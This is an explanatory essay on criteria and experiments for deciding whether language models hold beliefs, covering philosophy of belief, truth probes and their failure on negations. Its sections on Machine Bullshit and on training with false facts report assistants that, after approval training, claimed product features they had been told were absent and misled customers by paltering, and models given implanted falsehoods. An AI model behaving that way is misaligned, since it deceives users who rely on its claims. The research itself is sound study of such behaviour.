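# Criteria and experimental tests for belief in language models

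## What a test for belief in a language model has to show

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. If a user asks a language model how hot the oven should be for a cake, it will usually answer 350°F, the standard figure in American recipes. The answer is correct, but it does not settle whether the model believes that cakes bake at 350°F. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have been working out what further evidence would settle it.

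A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so measuring deception in a model requires a way to find out what the model believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of a model that interviews job candidates, recommends whom to hire, and supplies reasons. An employer would want to know whether those reasons influenced the recommendation, or whether the model based it on race or gender and produced a respectable justification afterwards.

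### Saying, supposing and believing

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) summarises the most common philosophical account, in which a belief is a mental state that expresses an attitude towards the truth of a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence states, so "Cakes bake at 350°F" and its French translation state the same proposition. Believing a proposition means taking it to be true. In experiments on models, "belief" means whatever state plays that role in the model's answers and decisions.

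Belief is one of several attitudes that can have the same proposition as their object. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) also lists desire, intention, hope and supposition. A model can suppose, at a user's request, that cakes bake at 450°F, and work out that the crust would brown sooner, without believing the figure is true. Saying that cakes bake at 450°F is even less closely tied to belief, since a model may say it because it is copying a recipe in its context, agreeing with the user, or playing a character who believes it.

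Belief also comes in degrees. Philosophers call a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1, a credence. In Chalmers's example, someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain today has a credence of 0.25 in rain. Full belief, by contrast, is either on or off. A model with a credence of 0.95 that the answer is 350°F and a model with a credence of 0.55 may well give the same answer to a plain question, so a single answer is little evidence of how strongly a model believes it.

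Wrong answers do not prove that a model lacks beliefs. Chalmers answers the objection that models are too unreliable to have beliefs by noting that people give many wrong answers too. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time plausibly has a false belief. Chalmers compares a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question to a person in a state that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing," which means having no definite belief, though perhaps one that holds in some contexts.

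### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers first pretrain a language model. They give it the opening of a passage, such as one from a web page, and have it predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next becomes slightly more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text.

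Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. People or other models rate its replies, and developers adjust the weights again to make the better-rated kinds of reply more likely. As Herrmann and Levinstein remark, this also makes models better at telling users what they want to hear, which is one reason to distrust a model's answer on its own. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes much as an author writes lines for a character in a story. On this view, the Assistant can have beliefs even if it is a mistake to attribute any to the underlying model.

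The context window is the text a model can use when it replies, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has added. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, stress that a model of the usual design resets completely between steps and keeps no lasting state beyond the text. Material in the window can therefore change an answer without changing the weights. If a model's instructions give 450°F as the right temperature, it may repeat that figure, then return to 350°F once the instructions are removed.

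Activations are the lists of numbers that the model computes, layer by layer, as it processes the text in its context window. Chalmers places active judgements in the activations and stored beliefs in the weights. Stored beliefs are like those of a sleeping person, who still believes that Paris is the capital of France without using that belief.

The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability after "New Orleans is in", and "banana" a low one. In sampling, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probabilities are not credences in the sense above, because "350°F" and "177°C" compete as continuations even though a cook can believe both at once.

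Many newer models, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls reasoning systems, generate intermediate steps before a final answer. These steps may be an unreliable record of what the model believes. Chalmers cites evidence that they often misstate what led to the answer, and they probably omit a good deal.

### What believing adds

Researchers have proposed five main criteria for telling whether a model believes a claim, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, or only repeats it. Truth-directedness means that the model formed its view, and keeps or drops it, according to whether the claim is true. Coherence means that it gives a matching answer in Celsius and rejects the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead. Integration means that it also accepts what follows from the claim, for instance about safety rules in a bakery kitchen or how fast the ovens wear out. Use means that the model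 acts on the claim, for example by programming a smart oven to heat to 350°F. Responsiveness to evidence means that the model adjusts its degree of belief by a suitable amount when it gets good evidence.

A belief's current strength does not determine how far new evidence should move it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) uses coin tosses to separate the two. An observer who starts out thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely should forecast a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss after seeing either one head in two tosses or a hundred heads in two hundred. One more head should raise the forecast to 0.6 in the first case but barely change it in the second.

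A model can meet any of these criteria in part. Herrmann and Levinstein treat each of their own four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) as a matter of degree, and they point out that people's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either.

### Where a test can look

A test can look at a model's answers and decisions, at its activations, or at the effects of further training. How much weight each deserves depends partly on an old dispute about what belief is. Dispositionalists define belief by the behaviour it corresponds to, so answers and decisions are their natural evidence. Representationalists define it by something inside the system that represents the world as being a certain way. Goldstein and Levinstein consider both views when they ask whether ChatGPT has a mind, but they discuss representations more.

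Answers and decisions are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can ask for the temperature in twenty different wordings, ask for a probability, or set a task that depends on the temperature without mentioning it. A mismatch between a model's answers and decisions seems to count against its having the belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet pays two dollars for each dollar at risk, anyone who believed the forecast would expect to gain 80 cents per dollar by accepting.

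Consistency alone would not be enough to show belief. In a separate essay, Wilder observes that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs (a clock, for example), and that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. For Wilder, the useful question is whether one can predict what the model will do from the beliefs a reasonable agent would have in its position.

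Behavioural evidence has another weakness that is specific to language models. Developers train them to reproduce human conversation, so any humanlike pattern in their behaviour could be imitation. Chandaria and colleagues, writing about consciousness, contrast this with animals, since nobody supposes that a dog learned to show pain by copying creatures in pain.

Researchers can get around this difficulty, at least in principle, by looking at the model's activations. They usually train a probe, which is a small classifier, to tell true statements from false ones using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are considering. A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry information about truth, but the model might not use that information. Researchers can check whether it does by steering,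 which means changing the activations along a chosen direction and seeing whether the output changes too.

By training a model further, researchers can study a claim whose origin they know. If the claim is true, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, a model that believes it will often give the same answer as one that merely repeats recipes. A false claim can make their answers differ. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F, then checked whether traces of that figure appeared in indirectly related tasks, such as estimating a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance. If they do, the training has changed more than one memorised reply.

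### Why paying for the truth does not work

Economists who want to know what a person believes often pay for accuracy. In the simplest version the researcher offers a choice between a dollar if one event happens and a dollar if another does, and the choice reveals which event the person thinks likelier. To get a number, the researcher can pay by the Brier score, a rule for scoring forecasts. The person announces a credence *x* in some claim and receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true, or 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone whose real credence is *p* then expects to receive, on average,

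*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²).

The slope of this expression in *x* is 2(*p* − *x*), so the expression is highest when *x* equals *p*. A cook who is 80% sure about 350°F expects 84 cents for announcing 0.8, 80 cents for announcing 1, and 75 cents for announcing 0.5. A cook who wants the money therefore does best by announcing their actual confidence.

A language model may not want to be paid for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein note that it cannot receive the payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care about money even if it had a bank account. Promising it a dollar for accuracy only adds a sentence to the context window. Developers could reward accurate forecasts during training instead, but that would change the model, and perhaps the state the researcher set out to measure. Smolin and Wilder write the payoffs of bets into their prompts, but they check whether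 the model's choices fit its other answers, which does not require the model to want the winnings.

Another reason Herrmann and Levinstein distrusted behaviour in 2024 was that models did little except output text and made no long-term plans. This reason is now much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents, which act in the world with limited human oversight, as increasingly capable but still prone to basic errors. An agent working through a long task makes many decisions that researchers can compare with its answers.

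In some ways, models are easier to test than people. A person who has just answered a question remembers the answer and may try to stay consistent with it. A researcher can reset a model between questions, or copy a conversation and continue each copy differently. Anyone who has the weights can also read every activation, change a single one and run the same question again, or retrain the model and compare it with the earlier version. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can study only the model's answers.

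Because a model can be copied and reset, it is unclear what holds the belief. Wilder lists three candidates: the model alone, the model with a particular set of instructions, and the model with an entire conversation. Suppose a model answers the same question with 350°F under one set of instructions and 450°F under another. The answers look incoherent if the model alone is the believer, but they look like ordinary disagreement if the model with each set of instructions is a separate believer.

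### Belief as a role, and "quasi-belief"

Many researchers define "belief" by its functional role, meaning how a state contributes to answers and decisions, and leave consciousness aside. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the everyday word without claiming that AI has a "mind" or "consciousness", and Smolin and Wilder set aside the question of what belief fundamentally is.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers supplies the term "quasi-belief" for this practice. A system has a quasi-belief that cakes bake at 350°F if an appropriate scheme for interpreting its behaviour would treat it as believing so. Interpretivism, a philosophical theory, defines belief itself this way. Chalmers grants that most philosophers reject interpretivism, in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. With the prefix "quasi-",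 researchers can keep the definition and stay neutral on whether quasi-beliefs are genuine beliefs.

The drawback is that quasi-beliefs are, in Chalmers's word, "cheap". A Roomba robot vacuum has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment if it carries a map. Congdon thinks this dilutes the idea too far, and adds that telling a model to play a villain can invert its quasi-beliefs at once, which makes them look more like predictions tied to a context than like a psychological state. This is a serious objection to any test that relies on a single conversation. It is less clearly evidence that models lack beliefs, because an actor playing a villain also says things the actor does not believe. The model's activations and its decisions outside the role could help to show whether the instruction changed only its words or also the state behind them.

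## Truth-directedness: whether belief must aim at truth

Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams introduced the phrase in his 1973 essay *Deciding to believe*, but *Believing Against the Evidence* points out that he offered it only as a rough summary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists three things Williams meant by it: people assess beliefs as true or false; to believe something is to believe that it is true; and someone who says "I believe it is raining" is cautiously claiming that it is raining.

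Williams used the idea that belief aims at truth to explain why nobody can believe at will. Someone who could acquire a belief just by deciding to, whether or not it was true, could hardly think of it as a belief, because they would know that it did not even purport to represent the truth. If a language model says to bake a cake at 350°F, whether it meets this criterion depends on why it gives that answer. It might do so because cakes do bake at 350°F, or only because recipes often contain the figure or users like to hear it.

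### Believing, assuming, imagining and guessing

In "On the Aim of Belief", J. David Velleman turned the slogan that belief aims at truth into a definition, which the Harvard lecture handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) sets out in detail. Velleman starts with acceptance, a broad attitude of regarding a claim as true. Someone who accepts a claim tends to act in ways that would get them what they want if the claim were true. Acceptance includes belief, but it also includes assumption and make-believe. For example, a child who imagines being an elephant and wishes for a drink uses an arm as a trunk and reaches towards a chair that stands for a pail of water. Velleman defines belief as accepting a claim with the aim of doing so only if it is true.

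Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, distinguish belief from assumption by how people form, revise and drop each attitude. A baker who assumes for a costing exercise that cakes bake at 450°F will keep the assumption for as long as the exercise requires, even after reading recipe books that give a different temperature, but a baker who believes it tends to give up the belief after reading the same books.

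Guessing is harder to separate from belief. In *Does belief have an aim?*, Owens (2003) describes a quizmaster who offers a contestant $1 million for correctly saying whether the world has more than 7 billion people. A contestant with no idea should guess, since silence wins nothing, but would not be justified in believing the answer. The guess still aims at truth. A person of ordinary height who is offered $1 million to guess that they are exactly seven feet tall can say the words but cannot sincerely make the guess. Owens concludes that guesses and beliefs share truth as their standard, but that a large enough prize makes it reasonable to guess without evidence and never makes it reasonable to believe without it. A model that answers every question may therefore be aiming at the truth each time and still only be guessing.

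### An aim, a function or a norm

Taken literally, the slogan that belief aims at truth means that every believer has the purpose of accepting a claim only if it is true. To meet this standard, a machine would need purposes of its own and would have to settle questions in pursuit of them. Owens objects that even in people, belief does not behave like a purpose, because purposes compete with one another. A stamp collector who wants only genuine Penny Blacks will eventually stop checking and buy, because checking takes time and the collector also wants some stamps. A quiz contestant who could win $1 million by answering a demography question weighs the risk of error against the money in the same way and guesses. If believing were a purpose too, the money should outweigh the wish to avoid one mistake about demography, yet a reasonable person stays agnostic about the answer.

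A defender could reply that belief serves only intellectual goals, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects. Owens doubts that anyone can separate these goals from practical ones, because practical concerns largely determine which subjects are worth having a view on. Owens's objection seems right if the "aim" of belief is read as a literal purpose. Shah and Velleman also gave up the literal reading, for the simpler reason that people get most of their beliefs from perception, without intending to.

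They replaced the purpose with a function, so on this reading a belief needs only some mechanism that tracks the truth, even if the believer doesn't know about it. Natural selection, education or training could have shaped the mechanism. A language model could qualify if its training had produced a process that makes it accept claims when they are true and drop them when they are false.

Wishful thinking is the obvious difficulty for the view that belief must aim at truth. People overestimate their own popularity, and evolution may have made them too quick to see predators, yet nobody denies that these are beliefs. Velleman answers that a truth-tracking mechanism must influence a belief but need not fully determine it. People who overrate their popularity do respond, if imperfectly, to evidence that others dislike them. This answer is plausible, but it also makes the requirement easier for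 machines to meet. A model that sometimes adopts a user's mistaken view could still have beliefs, provided that it also responds to evidence.

The Harvard handout credits two further counterexamples to a philosopher named Rosen. In the first, a world came into being fifteen years ago with its inhabitants already in it. Nothing designed their minds to track truth, but they clearly have beliefs. This suggests that how a mechanism works now matters more than its history. In the second, a history teacher tells a pupil to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The pupil tries to imagine only what is true, but imagining it does not amount to believing it. A model continuing an encyclopedia article may be in a similar position, producing true sentences because encyclopedias usually contain them. The handout suggests, on Velleman's behalf, that the pupil only forms mental pictures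 and does not regard anything as true. It is less clear how Velleman could reply in the case of a system that produces sentences.

Ralph Wedgwood reads the slogan that belief aims at truth as a norm, on which a belief is correct if and only if its content is true. The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares this to chess, where an act counts as a move only if the players can judge it by the rules. Shah and Velleman argue that belief needs such a norm in addition to its function. They start with someone who hears the president say that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction and wonders whether to believe it. This person can decide only by asking whether Iraq has the weapons. Shah and Velleman call this feature transparency. Supposing lacks it, because one can decide to suppose that Iraq has the weapons without having any view on whether it does.

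They argue that a truth-tracking mechanism cannot explain transparency. If the mechanism is weak enough to allow wishful thinking, truth is only one influence on belief, and a person deciding what to believe could also consider what would be pleasant. A mechanism strong enough to exclude such considerations would also exclude wishful beliefs, which plainly exist. They conclude that the concept of belief includes a standard of correctness. People apply this standard when they ask themselves what to believe, but hopes and fears can influence the beliefs they form without asking.

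No experiment could directly check whether a model meets this standard. Shah and Velleman argue that holding a state to the standard of truth means taking an attitude towards it, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to hold its states to that standard. Some philosophers would drop the norm. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, holds that belief has no special norms, only ordinary moral and personal reasons for believing things. Glüer and Wikforss would define belief by everything it does, including its role in reasoning. Researchers can look for acceptance that depends on truth, which Shah and Velleman suspect is what psychologists already study under the name of belief.

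### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Suppose that 30% of the relevant sentences in the training text name Sydney as Australia's capital, that the other 70% correctly name Canberra, and that nothing in the surrounding words shows which is coming. The usual penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right continuation. If the model gives Sydney a probability *q*, its average loss is

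−0.3 ln *q* − 0.7 ln(1 − *q*).

The slope of this expression in *q* is −0.3/*q* + 0.7/(1 − *q*), which is zero when *q* = 0.3. The average loss is therefore lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.3. If the model gave Sydney only 0.01, as a well-informed person might, its loss would be about 1.39. Like the Brier score, this loss favours an honest forecast, but the forecast is about what people have written, which may be wrong.

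In an influential 2022 argument, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan concluded from the training objective that a bare language model has no beliefs. At bottom, he wrote, such a model only predicts sequences of words. Some of the sequences state propositions, but only the people reading them care whether the propositions are true. Shanahan allowed that a model "contains" knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia knew Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) quotes the argument at length before answering it.

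Levinstein and Herrmann reply that the argument rests on a confusion between what a system is for and how it works. An investor may care only about profit but still have beliefs about companies, and use those beliefs to make money. Similarly, telling truth from falsehood could help a model predict text. In their later paper on standards for belief, Herrmann and Levinstein add that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains.

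A small change to the Sydney example shows how this could happen. Suppose half of the sentences come from reference works, where 2% name Sydney, and half from careless forum posts, where 58% do. The overall share is still 30%. A model that ignores the difference has an average loss of at least 0.61, but one that predicts 0.02 for reference works and 0.58 for forum posts has an average loss of about 0.39. Training therefore favours a model that tracks which writers get the capital right. The model could do this by representing which city is the capital and, separately, how reliable the writer is. It could also memorise what each kind of text tends to contain, which doesn't require representing which city is the capital.

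The reply refutes the claim that predicting text rules out belief, but it does not show that any model has beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann do not say that it does. They point to theoretical work describing environments in which accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, bring no advantage, and conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question. They also leave open Shanahan's worry that a model's internal states might not represent the world in a way that could be true or false.

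### Training on repeated falsehoods

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when falsehoods enter the training text of a model that has already learned the truth. They used four open models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each of 52 well-established facts, they paired the true answer with a plausible false one, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. They wrote passages giving one answer or the other in the style of news reports, encyclopedias, academic papers, forums and social media. Then they continued the models' pretraining on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or all of the passages gave the false answer.

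When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27 to 33% of the time, and at 90% and above more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Another 25 to 35% of answers typically matched neither option. Excluding those, about 10% of answers were false when 10% of the passages were, and somewhat under half were false when 50% of the passages were. These proportions are close to what we would expect from the Sydney example.

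A mechanism that tracked truth well should have protected the best-supported facts most, but Churina and colleagues found that familiar, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. The models do not seem to have treated their earlier training as strong evidence against the new text. They had little else to help them distinguish the false passages from the true ones, since both came in the same styles. Slocum and colleagues found that a source's credibility barely affects how well a false fact takes hold, which suggests that better clues might not have helped much.

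It is less clear that the models' beliefs changed. Churina and colleagues define a belief as a preference between two answers, measured as the log probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. A model that had merely learned a new phrase would show the same preference. They also tested for wider effects, and found that early in training the models could justify a false answer coherently. One model, for example, explained that helium's atomic number was 4 because it had four protons. After about a thousand training steps, the models still gave the false answers, but their justifications broke down into loops and fragments. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, also fell sharply. Some of what looks like a changed belief may therefore be damage to the model.

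The published examples also raise a doubt about the materials. One item replaces the hockey puck with a ball, but the sample news report and social media post both describe street hockey, in which players often use a ball. A model that learned from those two passages that hockey players hit a ball would not have learned anything false.

The researchers also copied activations from the original model into the retrained one, one layer at a time. This worked best near the final layers, where it restored the preference for the true answer in at most 56.8% of cases. Churina and colleagues infer that training on falsehoods rewrote the model's internal representation of the facts. Changes so close to the output could also mean that the model processes the question much as before and then reports a different answer. But for some facts the preference flipped much earlier, as when a model came to prefer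 "okapi" to "zebra" by the ninth layer.

### Being right and being liked

Post-training can change how much a model is rewarded for tracking the truth. Suppose developers reward the Sydney model whenever its answer matches an answer key. It gets the reward 70% of the time if it keeps naming Canberra at its old rate, and every time if it always names Canberra, so training pushes it towards the true answer. If developers instead reward answers the user likes, and the user thinks the capital is Sydney, training pushes the model towards saying Sydney.

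Rewarding a model for matching an answer key does not guarantee belief either. If a wrong answer is penalised no more than silence, the model does best by always answering, like Owens's contestant. This kind of reward favours good guesses, and would produce something closer to belief only if the model also learned to recognise when its evidence was too weak to support an answer. It also works only for questions whose answers the developers can check.

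Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied the effects of rewarding approval. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. In their main experiment, an assistant in a simulated shop helps a customer who wants a particular feature, such as 5G, but can see only prices. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third they told it that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest they gave it no information about the feature. A second language model then classified what the assistant told the customer. For Llama-3-8b, a small open model, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature changed as follows.

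| What the assistant knew | Before approval training | After approval training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training worked as its designers intended, with more than 80% of replies now getting the top satisfaction rating. But the assistant's claims about the product no longer reliably matched what it had read.

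To find out whether the model's beliefs had changed too, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the same products and took the probability of its first token as its credence, *p*. Fixed options prevent two correct phrasings from competing for probability. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index" of 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the model's credences and its claims. An honest model scores near 0, as does a consistent liar, whose claims depend on its credences in reverse. A model whose claims are unrelated to its credences scores near 1. Approval training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

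Optimistic claims alone can raise the index considerably. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that each of five products has a feature and 0.1 that each of five others does. If it claims the feature for only the first five, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it also claims the feature for four of the other five, *r* falls to one third and the index rises to 0.67, although its credences have not changed and its claims still match them for six of the ten products. The index measures how far claims diverge from credences, but it does not show whether the model has stopped caring about the truth or is lying selectively.

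Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth more than confused about the products. If so, approval training changed its assertions more than its beliefs. Owens makes the same distinction for people, observing that a false assertion is incorrect but that a liar makes one deliberately. Paltering, or misleading people with literally true statements, rose by 57.8% in the shop. This also supports the interpretation, because a system that picks out true statements in order to mislead presumably has some way of telling which statements are true.

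The evidence that the models' beliefs didn't change is indirect, because a multiple-choice answer is another output of the same model. Approval training might have changed the sales talk and left the multiple-choice answers unchanged only because nobody rated them. The trained models were also small and old by the standards of 2026, and developers now reward more than immediate satisfaction.

### Changing only the incentive

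Transparency suggests a test that can be applied to a single answer. A researcher gives a model the same evidence twice and changes only a reason that has no bearing on truth, such as a promised tip or an employer's interest in a sale. Someone deciding what to believe should ignore this change. If the model's answer changes, something other than the evidence is influencing it.

Liang and colleagues ran a version of this test on larger models. They told an assistant that it had to serve both the user, who wanted honest advice, and an institution with commercial interests. Unsupported claims rose by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and paltering rose by 9.7% in GPT-4o-mini. The judge scored rhetoric, so these results don't show whether the models changed their answers on a point of fact. Rhetoric is also hard to score. In the researchers' studies, human raters agreed with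 one another only slightly better than chance, although the judge matched the majority verdict 70 to 90% of the time.

Role-play is another possible explanation, since an instruction to serve a company may lead the model to play a salesperson. People would probably fail the test too, if it measured only what they said. Offered $1 million, most people would say they were seven feet tall without believing it. To learn whether an incentive has changed a belief, a researcher would need a second measure that the incentive does not affect. For example, the researcher could give a fresh copy of the model the same facts, without mentioning the company, and ask it to decide whether to buy the product for a customer who needs the feature. This could show what the model concludes from the facts alone. To find out whether the sales conversation had changed that conclusion, the researcher would have to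 continue that conversation and give the model a decision in which a false claim about the product would leave it worse off.

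## Four standards for belief-like representations and the probes tested against them

Researchers might be able to measure a model's beliefs from its activations without distortion from an incentive to please. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of computer scientists reported that probes could pick out true statements from activations alone. The probes then failed a simple test. In response, a paper by Herrmann and Levinstein, published in *Minds and Machines* in 2025, proposed four standards that a representation in a model should meet before anyone treats it as a belief.

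### Two ways to train a truth probe

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. About half were true, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and the rest false, such as "Rome is the name of a country". They ran each statement through Facebook's OPT-6.7b and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence, because activations at earlier words cannot reflect the words that follow. They then trained a small neural network on five of the subjects to predict from the activations whether a statement was true, and tested it on the sixth to check that it had learned more than facts about one subject.

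Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA-30b, a larger model with 60 layers. In the three late layers they tried, the probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of the scientific statements and 72 to 77% of the statements about companies.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made up of a claim and its negation. The probe gives the claim a number *p*⁺ between 0 and 1 and gives the negation a number *p*⁻. Training then reduces the average, over all the pairs, of

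(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "The earth orbits the sun" and 0.2 to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The numbers add up to 1.1, so the first term is 0.01. The smaller number is 0.2, so the second term is 0.04 and the total loss is 0.05. If a probe gave 0.5 to every sentence, the two numbers would always add up to 1, but the second term would make the loss 0.25.

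That second term also pushes the probe towards extreme outputs. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001, even if the model itself is unsure. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the method could at best reveal a model's full beliefs, since the probe's numbers are not credences.

Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate, and they did slightly better than the models' own answers about whether a statement was true. This raised the possibility that a model can represent a statement as true and still call it false. But on GPT-J, the only model in the study with the basic design of today's chatbots, the probes' accuracy averaged 62.1%.

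### Adding the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained hardly any negations. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated some of the statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the rebuilt probes on these negations. They also trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including the ones they had negated for the test, and on labelled negations from whichever of the two subjects was not being tested. These were the results for scientific facts:

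| Layer of LLaMA-30b | Original facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give a statement and its negation the same label, so it would be wrong about the negation whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18% here. Probes trained without negations scored between 18% and 50%, which suggests that they responded partly to whether the other words belonged together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do in both a statement and its negation.

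The method of Burns and colleagues did no better. On pairs made from the same statements, its accuracy was between 50 and 57%, and the lowest possible score for this method is 50%. Yet its loss was close to zero. In layer 56, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.990 and negated ones an average of 0.012, so it had learned to detect negation. A perfect negation detector gives every pair one number near 1 and one near 0, which is enough to bring the loss close to zero. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by adjusting the activations of affirmative and negated sentences to have the same average and spread, but the adjustment did not work here. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better adjustment might work.

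### Properties that coincide with truth

Negation is fairly easy to add to a dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann worry more about other properties that coincide with truth. They compare the problem to an image classifier trained on images that show cows only on grass and camels only on sand. It may learn to distinguish grass from sand, and then classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

A researcher who needs reliable labels has to leave out unsettled statements such as "France is hexagonal" or "We are morally responsible for our choices". Nearly all the true statements that remain are also commonly believed, easy to check online and acceptable to the scientific community. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would still score well. But it would go wrong on questions where the model might disagree with common opinion, which is where a researcher most needs it.

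Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, but it runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a claim being both true and commonly believed. It must then give 0.3 to the claim being false or not commonly believed. These numbers also add up to 1, so a probe that read them would perfectly satisfy the first part of the loss. Levinstein and Herrmann note that checking all the rules of probability would exclude some properties of this kind, but far from all.

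### Accuracy and the principle of charity

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard, a probe's readings of the candidate representation should be mostly correct on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the representation encodes credences, researchers can grade them with a scoring rule such as the Brier score. They could also include questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, to check that the credences are suitably uncertain.

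The standard follows from the reason for attributing beliefs to a model, which is that true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. If a supposed belief representation is mostly wrong and its errors don't affect performance, then something else explains the model's success, and calling the representation "belief" doesn't help explain it.

Herrmann and Levinstein choose accuracy as a standard, rather than reasonableness given the evidence, because researchers can test for it. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They also think that true beliefs explain success better than merely reasonable ones. Still, they call it tenable to require reasonableness instead, as a philosopher might. Developers could in principle give a model nothing but falsehoods to read, and a model that believed them would be wrong through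 no fault in its reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on specially written text, which would include those in which researchers implant false facts.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy to the principle of charity, which philosophers developed to explain how anyone could interpret a speaker of an unknown language. If the speaker says the same word whenever it starts to rain, an interpreter can take the word to mean "rain" only by assuming that the speaker is usually right about the weather. Donald Davidson concluded that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that most of the speaker's beliefs are true. The interpreter would start with simple topics, such as chairs and rain, and leave harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly limit their standard to plain, settled questions.

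David Lewis's version of the principle gives Herrmann and Levinstein less support. Lewis would attribute to others even the mistakes we would have made with their evidence and training, and Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that this is closer to reasonableness. The two versions agree when a model trained on ordinary text is asked where Paris is, but they differ if the training text puts Paris in Italy, because Lewis's version would attribute that mistake to the model.

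Charity also does not separate truth from properties that coincide with it. An interpreter who looks for a representation that is mostly true will also find the representation of what most people believe, because most of that is true. The choice of test statements can also mislead. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues object in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that studies of truth probes often use artificial datasets, which limits what the studies show about text that a model writes itself.

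### Coherence

Under this standard, the beliefs a probe reads from a model should be logically consistent or, if they are credences, should obey the rules of probability. The reading should also stay the same when only the wording changes, as in "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Finally, the method has to work for combinations of sentences. If a probe gives a credence of 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Proust was a French author", the rules of probability require it to give their conjunction a credence between 0.7 and 0.8.

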